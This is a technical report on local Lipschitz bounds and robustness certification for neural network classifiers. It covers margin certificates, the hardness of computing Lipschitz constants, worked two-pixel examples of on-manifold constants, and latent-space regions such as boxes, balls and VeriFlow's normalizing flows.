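# Local Lipschitz bounds and robustness certification for neural networks over data manifolds

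## Lipschitz constants, margins and generative models

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a proof that no change to an input, within a stated limit, alters the network's prediction. One standard way to prove this uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. The proof is short, but for most trained networks the constants anyone can compute are so large that it covers only tiny changes to the input.

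A global Lipschitz constant must hold for every possible array of pixels, and nearly all such arrays look like television static. Certification over a data manifold is an attempt to tighten this bound by considering only images that resemble real data. A second neural network, called a generator, defines which images those are.

### Scores, margins and small changes

An image classifier $f$ takes an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score per class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, and the margin is the highest score minus the second-highest. If $f$ gives 7.1 to "cat", 4.3 to "dog" and 0.6 to "ship", the label is "cat" and the margin is 2.8.

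A wide margin on one image does not by itself prove that nearby images get the same label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a different label. They found such a change, usually too faint to see, for every sample on every network they studied, and named the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, alterations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Tests with random noise are therefore a poor guide to the worst case, which is why people want proofs of robustness.

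Three norms are commonly used to measure whether a change $\delta$ to an image is "small". The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, ignoring sign, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations is larger. Brightening every pixel of a 28 by 28 image (784 pixels) by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$, 2.8 in $\ell_2$ and 78.4 in $\ell_1$. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in all three. The faint overall brightening is therefore the larger change in $\ell_2$, but ten times smaller in $\ell_\infty$. Distances below are $\ell_2$ unless marked otherwise.

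### The Lipschitz constant and the Jacobian

A function $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. The smallest $L$ for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of $f$. When the pair ranges over all inputs the constant is global. When both inputs must lie in some stated region it is local, and it can then only be smaller or equal.

We can find it from the Jacobian of $f$, the matrix of partial derivatives at a point, with one row per score and one column per pixel. Multiplying the Jacobian by a tiny change in the image gives approximately the change in the scores. Its operator norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. This is the largest singular value in $\ell_2$ and, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) explains, the largest sum of absolute values in any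 row in $\ell_\infty$.

If a region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the largest Jacobian norm $K$ on the region bounds the Lipschitz constant there. The segment from $x$ to $x'$ can be divided into tiny steps that all stay inside the region. Each step changes the output by at most $K$ times its length, so the total change is at most $K\|x-x'\|$. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that the bound is also tight for smooth functions.

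Without convexity, the Lipschitz constant can exceed the largest Jacobian norm. Suppose a thin ring of radius 1 has a small piece cut out, so that its two ends lie 0.1 apart, and a function's value at each point is the distance along the ring from one end. The slope is about 1 everywhere, but the values at the two ends differ by about 6.2 across a gap of 0.1, so the Lipschitz constant is about 62. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, state that the constant equals the largest Jacobian norm for any open set, but the ring is a counterexample. Convexity will matter later because the set of images that a generator produces is usually curved.

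### The margin certificate

Suppose the scores are $L$-Lipschitz and the image $x$ has label $y$ with margin $m$. A change $\delta$ to the image moves the score vector by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The label can change only if, for some other class $j$, the gap $f_y - f_j$ falls from at least $m$ to zero.

That gap is the inner product of the score list with a vector that has $+1$ in position $y$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt{2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap can therefore shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$, and so the label cannot change as long as

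$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) gave the certificate in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The factor is $\sqrt2$ rather than 2 because the smallest change that closes the gap lowers the winning score by $m/2$ and raises the rival score by $m/2$, a Euclidean distance of $m/\sqrt2$. Some Lipschitz functions change their scores in exactly this way, as *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) points out, so improving the factor requires knowing more about the network than $L$. The factor is 2 if input and score distances are both measured in $\ell_\infty$, and 1 if both are measured in $\ell_1$.

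For the cat above, with its margin of 2.8, an invented and generous value of $L=10$ gives a certified radius of $2.8/14.14$, or about 0.198. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, this allows a change of about 0.007 per pixel, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale image. The certificate also shows only that the prediction is stable, and the prediction may still be wrong, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A network that is confidently wrong at $x$ gives the same wrong answer throughout the certified ball.

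The local version goes back to Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, who gave the first formal guarantees tied to individual inputs. They observed that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat inside each class and changes sharply between classes. A global constant then reflects only the sharp transitions, however far they lie from the image in question. Their remedy was to bound the slopes only within a ball of radius $R$ around $x$. The price is that the proof covers nothing outside the ball. If $L_R$ is a constant valid inside it, the certified radius is

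$$\min\left\{\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L_R},\; R\right\}.$$

If the region has another shape, $R$ is the distance from $x$ to the region's nearest edge. (Hein and Andriushchenko bounded the difference between two scores directly, which removes the $\sqrt2$.) The cap is easy to forget. The following calculations use the same cat, with invented local constants.

| Where $L$ holds | $L$ | $m/(\sqrt2 L)$ | Certified radius |
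|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 10 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Ball of radius 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.660 | 0.500 |
| Ball of radius 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.619 | 0.600 |
| Ball of radius 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

Without the cap, the formula would give 0.66 in the second row, but the Lipschitz bound doesn't cover distances between 0.5 and 0.66, where the network might be steep. A larger ball raises the cap but also includes steeper regions, so the best radius is intermediate, here a little above 0.6. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem takes the maximum over all $R$.

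Hein and Andriushchenko reported local Lipschitz bounds up to 8 times smaller than global ones. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the sources of looseness in their bound separately. On an ordinarily trained network, their computed bound was about 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. That slope was only 1.13 times the steepest one found near the data points, and the smallest successful attack was 1.82 times the radius that the local slope would give. All three figures are estimates because a search can miss the steepest place. Most of the looseness in that network's bound seems to have come from how it was computed, and very little from its global scope. If that holds more widely, the main benefit of restricting the region is that it allows a tighter computation.

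### Why exact computation is out of reach

Most of the networks in this literature alternate linear layers with ReLUs. A ReLU is either on, passing a positive input through unchanged, or off, replacing a negative input with zero. For a fixed on/off pattern, the network is linear, and its Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices with the contributions of the off units removed. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm of this Jacobian over all patterns that some input produces.

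The slope is undefined at the kinks, where a unit's input is exactly zero, so the theory uses limits of the Jacobians at nearby points. Software can return the wrong slope there. Jordan and Dimakis give the example $2x-\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, which equals $x$ and so has a slope of 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at zero.

With $n$ units there may be $2^n$ patterns, and Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that no general shortcut exists unless P equals NP. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in the large class NP, which few people expect. Their proof needs only one hidden layer. They choose weights so that the squared norm of the Jacobian equals

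$$\sum_i (h_i\cdot\sigma)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the list of zeros and ones recording which units are on, and the $h_i$ are vectors that encode some other problem. They also arrange for every pattern to occur at some input. Finding the largest norm then amounts to maximising a convex quadratic over the corners of a cube, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

Even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost linearly with the network's size.

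Computing Lipschitz constants remains hard even when a network has few inputs, so working in a generator's low-dimensional latent space does not remove the difficulty. A network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and $n$ units per hidden layer can have on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear pieces. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that going through these pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method, again under the exponential time hypothesis. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard for deep networks even with a single input.

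All of this concerns worst cases. Jordan and Dimakis also computed exact constants with an integer-programming solver, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* that this method can handle only networks of up to tens of neurons.

For anything larger, people compute upper bounds. The simplest one, which Szegedy and colleagues already used, rests on the fact that the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. A ReLU has constant 1, so multiplying the operator norms of the weight matrices gives a valid bound. It can be a terrible one. Scaman and Virmaux trained a ten-layer network with two inputs, few enough to search for the steepest slope on a fine grid. The search found 17.1 and the product was 19,248. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, they got $3.62\times10^7$,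 and with that constant even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only two ten-millionths. (Some designers avoid the problem by building networks to have a small constant from the start.)

An upper bound on $L$ that is too large is safe, but it shrinks the certified radius. A verification method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything that is true; *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the same definitions. Certificates from an upper bound on $L$ are sound but usually incomplete.

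An estimate of $L$ from below does not give this protection. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, sampled slopes around an image and used extreme value statistics to estimate the largest. The resulting score, CLEVER, is useful for comparing networks but is not a certificate, because the true constant may exceed the estimate. Deciding robustness exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A failed certification is only weak evidence of a nearby adversarial example, because the bound may be loose.

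### Generators, latent spaces and the manifold hypothesis

Pictures of handwritten digits differ in a fairly small number of ways, such as slant, stroke width and the size of a loop, even though each picture has 784 pixels. The manifold hypothesis holds that real data such as these lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold in pixel space. A manifold is a possibly curved set that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does. Froese and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a common assumption in practice, and this report uses it only as a working assumption.

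A generator $g$ makes the assumption usable. This neural network takes a short list of numbers $z$, the latent vector, and returns an image. The latent space is the set of all such vectors. To produce a random image, one draws each coordinate of $z$ from the generator's prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes $g(z)$.

The generator $g$ commonly comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a variational autoencoder (VAE). A GAN trains $g$ against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A VAE trains an encoder to map images to distributions over latent vectors, and a decoder, which serves as $g$, to map latent vectors back to images. The difference hardly matters for certification, because after training either generator is a fixed function from a Gaussian vector to an image.

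If $z$ has 20 coordinates, the images that $g$ can produce form a set of at most 20 dimensions in 784-dimensional pixel space. One can then pick a region of latent space, usually a latent box in which each coordinate lies in its own interval, and ask how fast the classifier changes over the images generated from it. Whether those images are faithful to real data must be tested separately. The latent box is convex, but its image set usually is not, so the largest Jacobian norm of $f$ over the image set need not bound the Lipschitz constant there. One has to either enclose the images in a larger convex region or measure distance in latent space.

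## Deciding which Lipschitz constant to bound

A Lipschitz constant depends on which pairs of inputs are compared and how the distance between them is measured. There are at least five sensible choices for a classifier $f$ and a generator $g$, and papers use "local Lipschitz constant" for different ones. Their values can differ by a factor of ten or more on the same network, and they support different conclusions.

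### The five constants

In this table, "the radius" is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$ times the constant, as in the margin certificate above.

| Constant | Both inputs range over | Distance | What a user may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global constant of $f$ | all inputs | pixels | No change smaller than the radius alters the label, at any image |
| Constant on a pixel ball | a ball of radius $R$ around one image | pixels | The same for that one image, with the radius capped at $R$ |
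| Constant on an image box | a box containing every image from a latent box | pixels | For any image in the box, every other input in the box within the radius has the same label |
| On-manifold constant | the image set alone | pixels | The same, but only for images that $g$ produces from that latent box |
| Composed constant of $f$ after $g$ | the latent box | latent space | No latent change smaller than the radius alters the label, as long as it stays in the latent box |

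All five constants describe the network's scores. As Brau and colleagues point out, the label cannot be Lipschitz unless it never changes, because it jumps at the decision boundary. The global constant is attractive because, once it is known, certifying a new image takes a single run of the network.

A smaller constant often goes by the same name as the ball constant. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) fixes one input of the pair at the image in question and lets only the other vary. For a single ReLU on the interval from $-3$ to $1$, the constant is 1 when both inputs are free. With one input fixed at the centre, $-1$, the ratio is largest when the other input is $1$, where the output rises by 1 over a distance of 2, so the constant is 0.5. The fixed-input constant is enough to certify the central image, since a certificate only compares that image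 with altered copies of it, but it does not apply to neighbouring images.

Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Sparse Local Lipschitz Predictors*, also fix one input, and they compute the radius around it. They find how far an image can move before any of a chosen set of inactive ReLUs might switch on, and within that distance they drop those units from the weight matrices. Their certified radius is the smaller of this distance and a margin-based radius. In typical settings, the resulting local constant was two to three times smaller than the global one.

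The composed constant has different units from the others. Replacing $g(z)$ with $g(z/100)$ and making the latent box a hundred times as wide divides the composed constant by 100, although the classifier and the images stay the same. Judging whether a composed constant of 0.3 is large or small therefore requires knowing how widely the prior spreads its latent vectors.

A latent radius can still be a useful guarantee on its own. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies image classifiers this way, although with randomized smoothing rather than a Lipschitz constant. Smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and here the noise is added to the latent vector. The paper's theorem guarantees that the smoothed prediction stays the same for every latent change up to a stated length.

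Converting a latent radius $\rho$ into a pixel radius requires a constant $c>0$ such that the generator satisfies $\|g(z)-g(z')\|\ge c\,\|z-z'\|$. Any generated image within pixel distance $c\rho$ of $g(z)$ then comes from a latent vector within $\rho$ of $z$. A Lipschitz bound on $g$ does not provide such a $c$, because it only limits how far apart the images can be.

Adding pairs of points cannot lower a Lipschitz constant, so the on-manifold constant is at most the image-box constant, which is at most the global constant. The ball constant is also at most the global constant, but the ball and image-box constants have no fixed order unless one region contains the other.

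### A worked example

Take a generator with one latent coordinate and "images" of two pixels, which for simplicity may be negative:

$$g(z)=(z,\,|z|),\qquad f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-0.1).$$

The image set is a V with its corner at the origin. If $f$ is the gap between two class scores, with positive values meaning class A and negative values class B, the certified radius is $|f|/L$, without the factor of $\sqrt2$.

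The gradient of $f$ is $(1,0)$ where the ReLU is off and $(11,-10)$ where it is on. The longer of these has length $\sqrt{221}\approx14.9$, which is the global constant. But the ReLU never switches on along the V, because $z-|z|-0.1$ is $-0.1$ for $z\ge0$ and lower for $z<0$. So $f(g(z))=z$, and the composed constant is exactly 1. The generator's own constant is $\sqrt2$, because a step of 1 in $z$ moves both pixels by 1.

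| | $z$ in $[-1,-0.5]$ | $z$ in $[0.5,1]$ | $z$ in $[-1,1]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global constant of $f$ | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Ball of radius 0.25 around the middle image | 1 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Tightest image box | 1 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| On-manifold constant | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Composed constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Global constant of $f$ times constant of $g$ | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

For $z$ between $-1$ and $-0.5$, the tightest box has $x_1$ in $[-1,-0.5]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.5,1]$. The ReLU's input is at most $-1.1$ there, so $f$ is $x_1$ and the constant is 1. For $z$ between 0.5 and 1, both pixels range over $[0.5,1]$. The generator always sets them equal, but the box also includes $(1,0.5)$, where the ReLU's input is 0.4 and $f$ is 5. The two stretches of the V are mirror images and $f$ changes equally slowly along both, but only the second box includes part of the steep region.

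At the image $g(0.5)=(0.5,0.5)$ the gap is 0.5, and the nearest zero of $f$ is $(0,0.5)$, at distance 0.5. The global constant certifies a radius of only $0.5/14.9\approx0.034$. The ReLU stays off within a radius of $0.1/\sqrt2\approx0.071$ of this image, so the local constant certifies 0.071, about twice as much. At $g(-0.5)$ the steep region is 0.78 away, so the local constant on a ball of radius 0.5 is 1. This certifies a radius of 0.5, which is the exact distance to the nearest zero of $f$.

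The on-manifold constant is 1, which is larger than the constant for either arm of the V. Along each arm, a step of 1 in $z$ changes $f$ by 1 and moves the image by 1.41, a ratio of 0.71. Between $g(1)=(1,1)$ and $g(-1)=(-1,1)$, $f$ changes by 2 over a distance of 2, a ratio of 1. No ratio is higher, because two images are always at least as far apart as their first pixels. If a method cuts the latent space into boxes and bounds the Lipschitz constant of $f$ separately on the images from each, the largest of those bounds may not hold for two images from different boxes.

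Composed constants don't have this problem. The straight segment between two latent vectors in a large box passes through a series of small boxes, so the total change along it is at most the largest of their constants times the segment's length.

### The product bound and its slack

The composed constant is never more than the product of the separate constants. Write $L_f$ for the constant of $f$ and $L_g$ for that of $g$. For any two latent vectors,

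$$\|f(g(z))-f(g(z'))\|\;\le\;L_f\,\|g(z)-g(z')\|\;\le\;L_f\,L_g\,\|z-z'\|,$$

and dividing by $\|z-z'\|$ gives the claim. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, proves the general version for any two composed functions, and applying it layer by layer gives the familiar product of weight-matrix norms.

The first inequality involves only images that $g$ produces, so either the on-manifold constant or the image-box constant can replace $L_f$. In the example, this lowers the bound from 21.0 to $1\times1.41=1.41$, so nearly all of the slack came from a steep region where $g$ produces no images.

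The remaining factor of 1.41 has to do with direction. The Jacobian of the joined network is the product of the two Jacobians,

$$J_{f\circ g}(z)=J_f(g(z))\,J_g(z),$$

and its norm equals the product of their norms only if the direction in which $g$ moves the image fastest is also the direction in which $f$ is most sensitive. On the right arm, $g$ moves the image diagonally, along $(1,1)$, while $f$ responds only to the first pixel.

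Direction alone can make the gap between the product and the composed constant arbitrarily large. If we keep $g$ but change the classifier to $100\,(x_2-|x_1|)$, its gradient has norm about 141 at every image on the V except the corner, but is perpendicular to the V. The score is zero at every generated image, so the composed constant is 0, while the product is 200. Something similar seems likely in real image classifiers, which can be sensitive in hundreds of pixel directions when the generator moves in perhaps twenty of them. The size of the gap for a given pair of networks has to be measured.

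Both factors in the product must also measure pixel changes in the same norm. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) measures the generator's movement in the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The $\ell_1$ norm is at least as large as every other $\ell_p$ norm, so a bound on the movement in $\ell_1$ stays valid with a classifier constant measured in $\ell_2$. If the generator's constant instead limits only the largest change to any pixel, a 784-pixel image may have moved by up to $\sqrt{784}=28$ times that amount in $\ell_2$, and leaving out this factor makes the certificate false.

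### Distance along the images and distance across the gap

If we skip the image box and evaluate the slope of $f$ only at images $g$ can produce, the largest slope is a valid on-manifold Lipschitz constant, but for a different distance.

Geometers distinguish two distances on a curved set, as *Gromov-Hausdorff versus Hausdorff distances for Euclidean submanifolds with positive reach* (2026) explains. The extrinsic distance is the straight-line distance. The intrinsic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays in the set (strictly, the infimum of the path lengths). If the slope of $f$ along the set is at most $K$ everywhere, the tiny-steps argument from the previous section shows that the score changes by at most $K$ times the length of any path in the set from one image to another. The argument doesn't bound the change in terms of the straight-line distance, because the straight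 line between the two images may leave the set.

Suppose the images form two parallel sheets, one at $x_2=0$ and the other at $x_2=0.01$, and let

$$f(x)=500\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.004)-500\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.006).$$

The score is 0 everywhere on the lower sheet and 1 everywhere on the upper one. The Jacobian of $f$ is zero at every image, in every direction, including those that leave the sheets. An estimate based only on these Jacobians would give a constant of 0 and an unlimited certified radius. But the score changes from 0 to 1 across the gap, where the generator produces no images. Two images facing each other across the gap are 0.01 apart, so the true on-manifold constant is 100.

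A single latent box cannot produce two separate sheets, because a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. But it can produce a hairpin, with two long strands 0.01 apart joined at one end by a wide loop. If the loop has length 2 and the score rises evenly from 0 to 1 around it, the slope along the images is at most 0.5, while the Lipschitz constant across the gap is still 100. If the generator traces the hairpin at unit speed, the composed constant is also 0.5, which correctly bounds the effect of small latent changes but badly understates the possible effect of small pixel changes.

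For some purposes, it is better to measure distance along the set. Cerviño, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds*, use this distance to define a "manifold Lipschitz constant" and train networks to keep it small. One of their test problems has two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons, with one labelled point and 200 unlabelled points in each. A good classifier should be flat along each moon and change sharply between them. Unlike a limit on the manifold constant, a limit on the straight-line constant penalises this sharp change. Ignoring the change across the gap makes sense for their goal of learning from few labels.

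A certificate against altered pixels must account for straight-line distance, because whoever alters the pixels does not have to stay on the data manifold. *Enhanced Expressive Power and Fast Training of Neural Networks by Random Projections* (2018) suggests in passing that this distance is perhaps the natural one for input data in practice. Here, "on-manifold constant" means the constant measured with straight-line distance.

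One can convert between the two distances if the set is $C$-quasiconvex, meaning that any two of its points can be joined by a path inside it that is at most $C$ times as long as the straight line between them. A slope bound of $K$ along such a set gives a straight-line constant of at most $CK$. For convex sets, $C$ is 1. For the V it is $\sqrt2$, and $\sqrt2\times0.71\approx1$, which agrees with the table. For the ring with a piece cut out, from the previous section, it is about 62. *Shortcut Laakso spaces, pure PI unrectifiability and differentiability of Lipschitz functions* (2025) proves that if closed pieces cover such a set and the constant on each piece is at most $L$, the constant on the whole set is at most $CL$. This is the correct way to combine on-manifold bounds from neighbouring latent boxes.

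Compact manifolds are quasiconvex, according to *Lipschitz continuity of expected value under decision-dependent uncertainty with moving support* (2025), so a finite $C$ exists, but finding its value is difficult. For smooth sets, one can sometimes get a value from the reach $\tau$, which is the smallest distance from the set to its medial axis, the points that have more than one nearest point in the set. *Building confidence regions for Reeb graphs using the interleaving distance* (2026) recalls a theorem that if two points in the set are a straight-line distance $s<2\tau$ apart, the distance between them along the set is at most $2\tau\arcsin(s/2\tau)$. This is the length of the arc that a chord of length $s$ cuts from a circle of radius $\tau$, and it is never more than $\pi/2$, about 1.57, times $s$.

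The theorem is of little use for generators. The two sheets have a reach of 0.005, half the gap, so the theorem just fails to cover pairs of points that face each other. The V has a reach of zero because its medial axis extends to the corner, and generators built from ReLUs often produce such corners. Measuring $C$ directly would require comparing path length with pixel distance for every pair of latent vectors, which looks no easier than the original problem.

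Certification methods therefore enclose the image set in a convex region and bound the slope of $f$ over the whole region, which contains every straight segment between two images. Jordan and Dimakis need convexity because their proof that the largest Jacobian norm equals the local constant integrates the slope along such a segment. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues make this requirement explicit in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*. Their algorithm, PROLIP, computes an image box for a latent box and then bounds the constant of $f$ on the image box. In the two-sheet example, any convex enclosure includes the gap, where the slope is 500. The resulting bound of 500 is five times the true constant of 100, but it is sound, unlike the earlier answer of 0.

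Using a convex region need not make the constant much larger. The smallest convex region containing the V for $z$ in $[-1,1]$ is the triangle with corners $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The ReLU is off throughout the triangle, so the constant there is 1, the same as on the manifold. The jump to 14.9 comes from using a box, which also contains points such as $(1,0)$. A better-fitting convex shape would avoid the jump but require more computation.

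### Statements about pairs and statements about single inputs

A Lipschitz bound constrains pairs of inputs, so refuting it takes two inputs whose scores differ by more than the bound allows for the distance between them. By contrast, a single input with another label is enough to refute the claim that every input in a region gets the label "cat".

Computer scientists call the first kind a safety property and the second a hyperproperty, or relational property. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) classifies a bound on a network's Lipschitz constant as a hyperproperty and ordinary local robustness as a safety property. A bound on the ball constant with one input fixed at a known image is a safety property, because only the other input varies.

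Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, show how to hand a Lipschitz bound to a verifier that understands only safety properties. They build a larger network that takes a pair of inputs, runs a copy of $f$ on each, and returns

$$K\,\|x-x'\|_\infty-\|f(x)-f(x')\|_\infty .$$

The constant is at most $K$ exactly when this output is never negative. The construction is exact because a ReLU network can compute absolute values and maxima. But the verifier has to search over pairs of points, so a problem with 784 pixels has 1,568 inputs and two copies of every unit. Boetius and Leue left the experiments to future work.

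They also explain why a guarantee for all inputs cannot require every two inputs within some small distance of each other to share a label. A chain of small steps connects any two images, so the network would then have to give every input the same label. A Lipschitz bound avoids this because it lets the scores change gradually until the label changes. Boetius and Leue also describe a version that uses only labels. The network gets an extra class meaning "not robust here", and two nearby inputs must share a label unless at least one falls in that class.

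Mangal and colleagues suggest that most robustness research has focused on labels in a region because tools for safety properties are more mature. They instead study a property of random pairs of generated images. To make it tractable, they use the Jacobian bound on a convex region, which lets the verifier bound the slope at each input without comparing pairs.

A bound on pairs is harder to obtain, but it is reusable. One constant for an image box serves every image in the box, each with its own margin, whereas a proof that the label is constant in one region has to be redone for the next. For a single region, however, the bound can be much weaker than a direct proof. On the box where both pixels of the example lie in $[0.5,1]$, $f$ is never below 0.5, so the label is constant and a direct check would confirm it. The Lipschitz certificate from the centre of the box has a gap of 0.75 and a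 constant of 14.9, so it covers a radius of only 0.05, while the corners are 0.35 away. The scores in this box change steeply, but upwards, away from the decision boundary, and a Lipschitz constant does not distinguish changes that threaten the label from changes that make it safer.

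## Choosing a latent region and enclosing its images

To bound a classifier on generated images, one first chooses a latent region, which determines the images the guarantee covers. One then encloses all the images from that region in a shape that is practical to compute with, such as a box in pixel space. The bound must also hold for any other pixel arrays in the enclosure, so a loose enclosure can make the bound too weak to be useful even if the region was well chosen.

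### Segments, boxes and balls

The simplest region is a segment, the set of latent vectors $e_1+\alpha(e_2-e_1)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The endpoints are usually the encodings of two images. If $e_1$ encodes a photograph of a face and $e_2$ encodes its mirror image, a good decoder turns the vectors in between into views of the head at intermediate angles. A segment can therefore represent a change such as a head turning, which no pixel norm describes well, but only one change at a time. In a latent space of two or more dimensions, a segment has probability zero under the prior, so probabilistic statements about segments assume another distribution, normally the uniform distribution along the segment.

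A latent box lets every coordinate vary independently. Since the coordinates of a Gaussian prior are also independent, the probability mass of a box $B$ with sides $[l_j,u_j]$ is a product,

$$P(B)=\prod_j\big(\Phi(u_j)-\Phi(l_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, use this formula for generators that plan the paths of vehicles and drones. If several boxes do not overlap, their probabilities simply add up. Boxes are also convenient because most verification software expects each input to lie in an interval.

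The third common shape is a ball, which contains all latent vectors within some distance of a centre. The squared length of a Gaussian vector follows a chi-squared distribution, so the prior mass of a ball around the origin is also a standard function of its radius. The table below compares boxes and balls centred on the origin that contain 95% of the prior mass.

| Latent coordinates | Half-width of the box | Distance to the box's corners | Radius of the ball |
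|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 13.5 | 5.60 |
| 100 | 3.47 | 34.7 | 11.15 |

A typical latent vector has length about 4.5 in 20 dimensions and 10 in 100. The corners of the box are at least three times as far from the origin, where vectors drawn from the prior almost never fall, but a certificate for the box must hold there too. This affects the bounds from the first layer onwards. In 20 dimensions, a unit that sums all the coordinates with weight 1 ranges over about $\pm60$ on the box but only $\pm25$ on the ball. The box is better for a unit that depends on a single coordinate, which ranges over $\pm3.0$ on the box and $\pm5.6$ on the ball.

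The latent region can also be a convex polytope, a shape that *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses in the two-dimensional latent space of a front camera's images. Polytopes fit irregular groups of images better, but their mass usually has no simple formula. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) instead expresses many kinds of image change as directions in latent space.

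For a GAN or a VAE, the probability mass of a latent region is a lower bound on the probability of its image set, because latent vectors outside the region may produce some of the same images. The two probabilities are equal if the generator never maps two latent vectors to the same image.

### VeriFlow and high-density sets

A normalizing flow is a generator with this property. It has as many latent coordinates as pixels, and every layer is invertible. *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index* (2026) takes a ball in a flow's Gaussian latent space and relies on the ball's image in data space having exactly the same probability.

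A ball with a known probability need not contain the most typical data. A flow $F$ stretches some parts of latent space more than others, and stretching dilutes the density:

$$p_{\text{data}}(F(z))=\frac{p_{\text{latent}}(z)}{|\det J_F(z)|}.$$

A latent vector near the origin can therefore produce an image of low density if $F$ stretches strongly there. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) avoids this by using only flows whose Jacobian determinant is constant, so the density of an image is a fixed multiple of the density of its latent vector. If the latent density depends only on a norm and falls as the norm grows, the images above any density threshold are exactly those that $F$ produces from a ball around the origin in that norm. To get the densest region that holds 1% of the probability, one sets the ball's radius to the first percentile of the latent norm.

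Additive coupling layers are a simple way to get a constant determinant. Each layer splits its input into two parts $(a,b)$ and returns $(a,\,b+m(a))$, where $m$ can be any network. Subtracting $m(a)$ from the second part inverts the layer. The Jacobian is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant is 1 whatever $m$ is. VeriFlow alternates these layers with invertible linear ones, whose determinants are also constant. If $m$ uses ReLUs, the whole flow is piecewise linear, so ordinary verifiers can handle it.

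Abu Zaid and colleagues also replace the Gaussian prior with a Laplacian one. The Laplacian density depends on the $\ell_1$ norm, so the balls have flat faces that can be given to a solver as linear constraints.

They tested the idea on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, with a separate flow for each digit and classifiers of about 90% accuracy. They tried to verify that whenever the classifier picks a certain digit, it does so with high confidence, defined as that digit's score minus a tenth of the sum of the other nine. The property was false, and the solver Marabou returned counterexamples. These looked like noise when Marabou could search all 10 by 10 images, but like sevens and eights when it could search only the densest 1% for those digits. The recognizable digits are far more useful for fixing the classifier.

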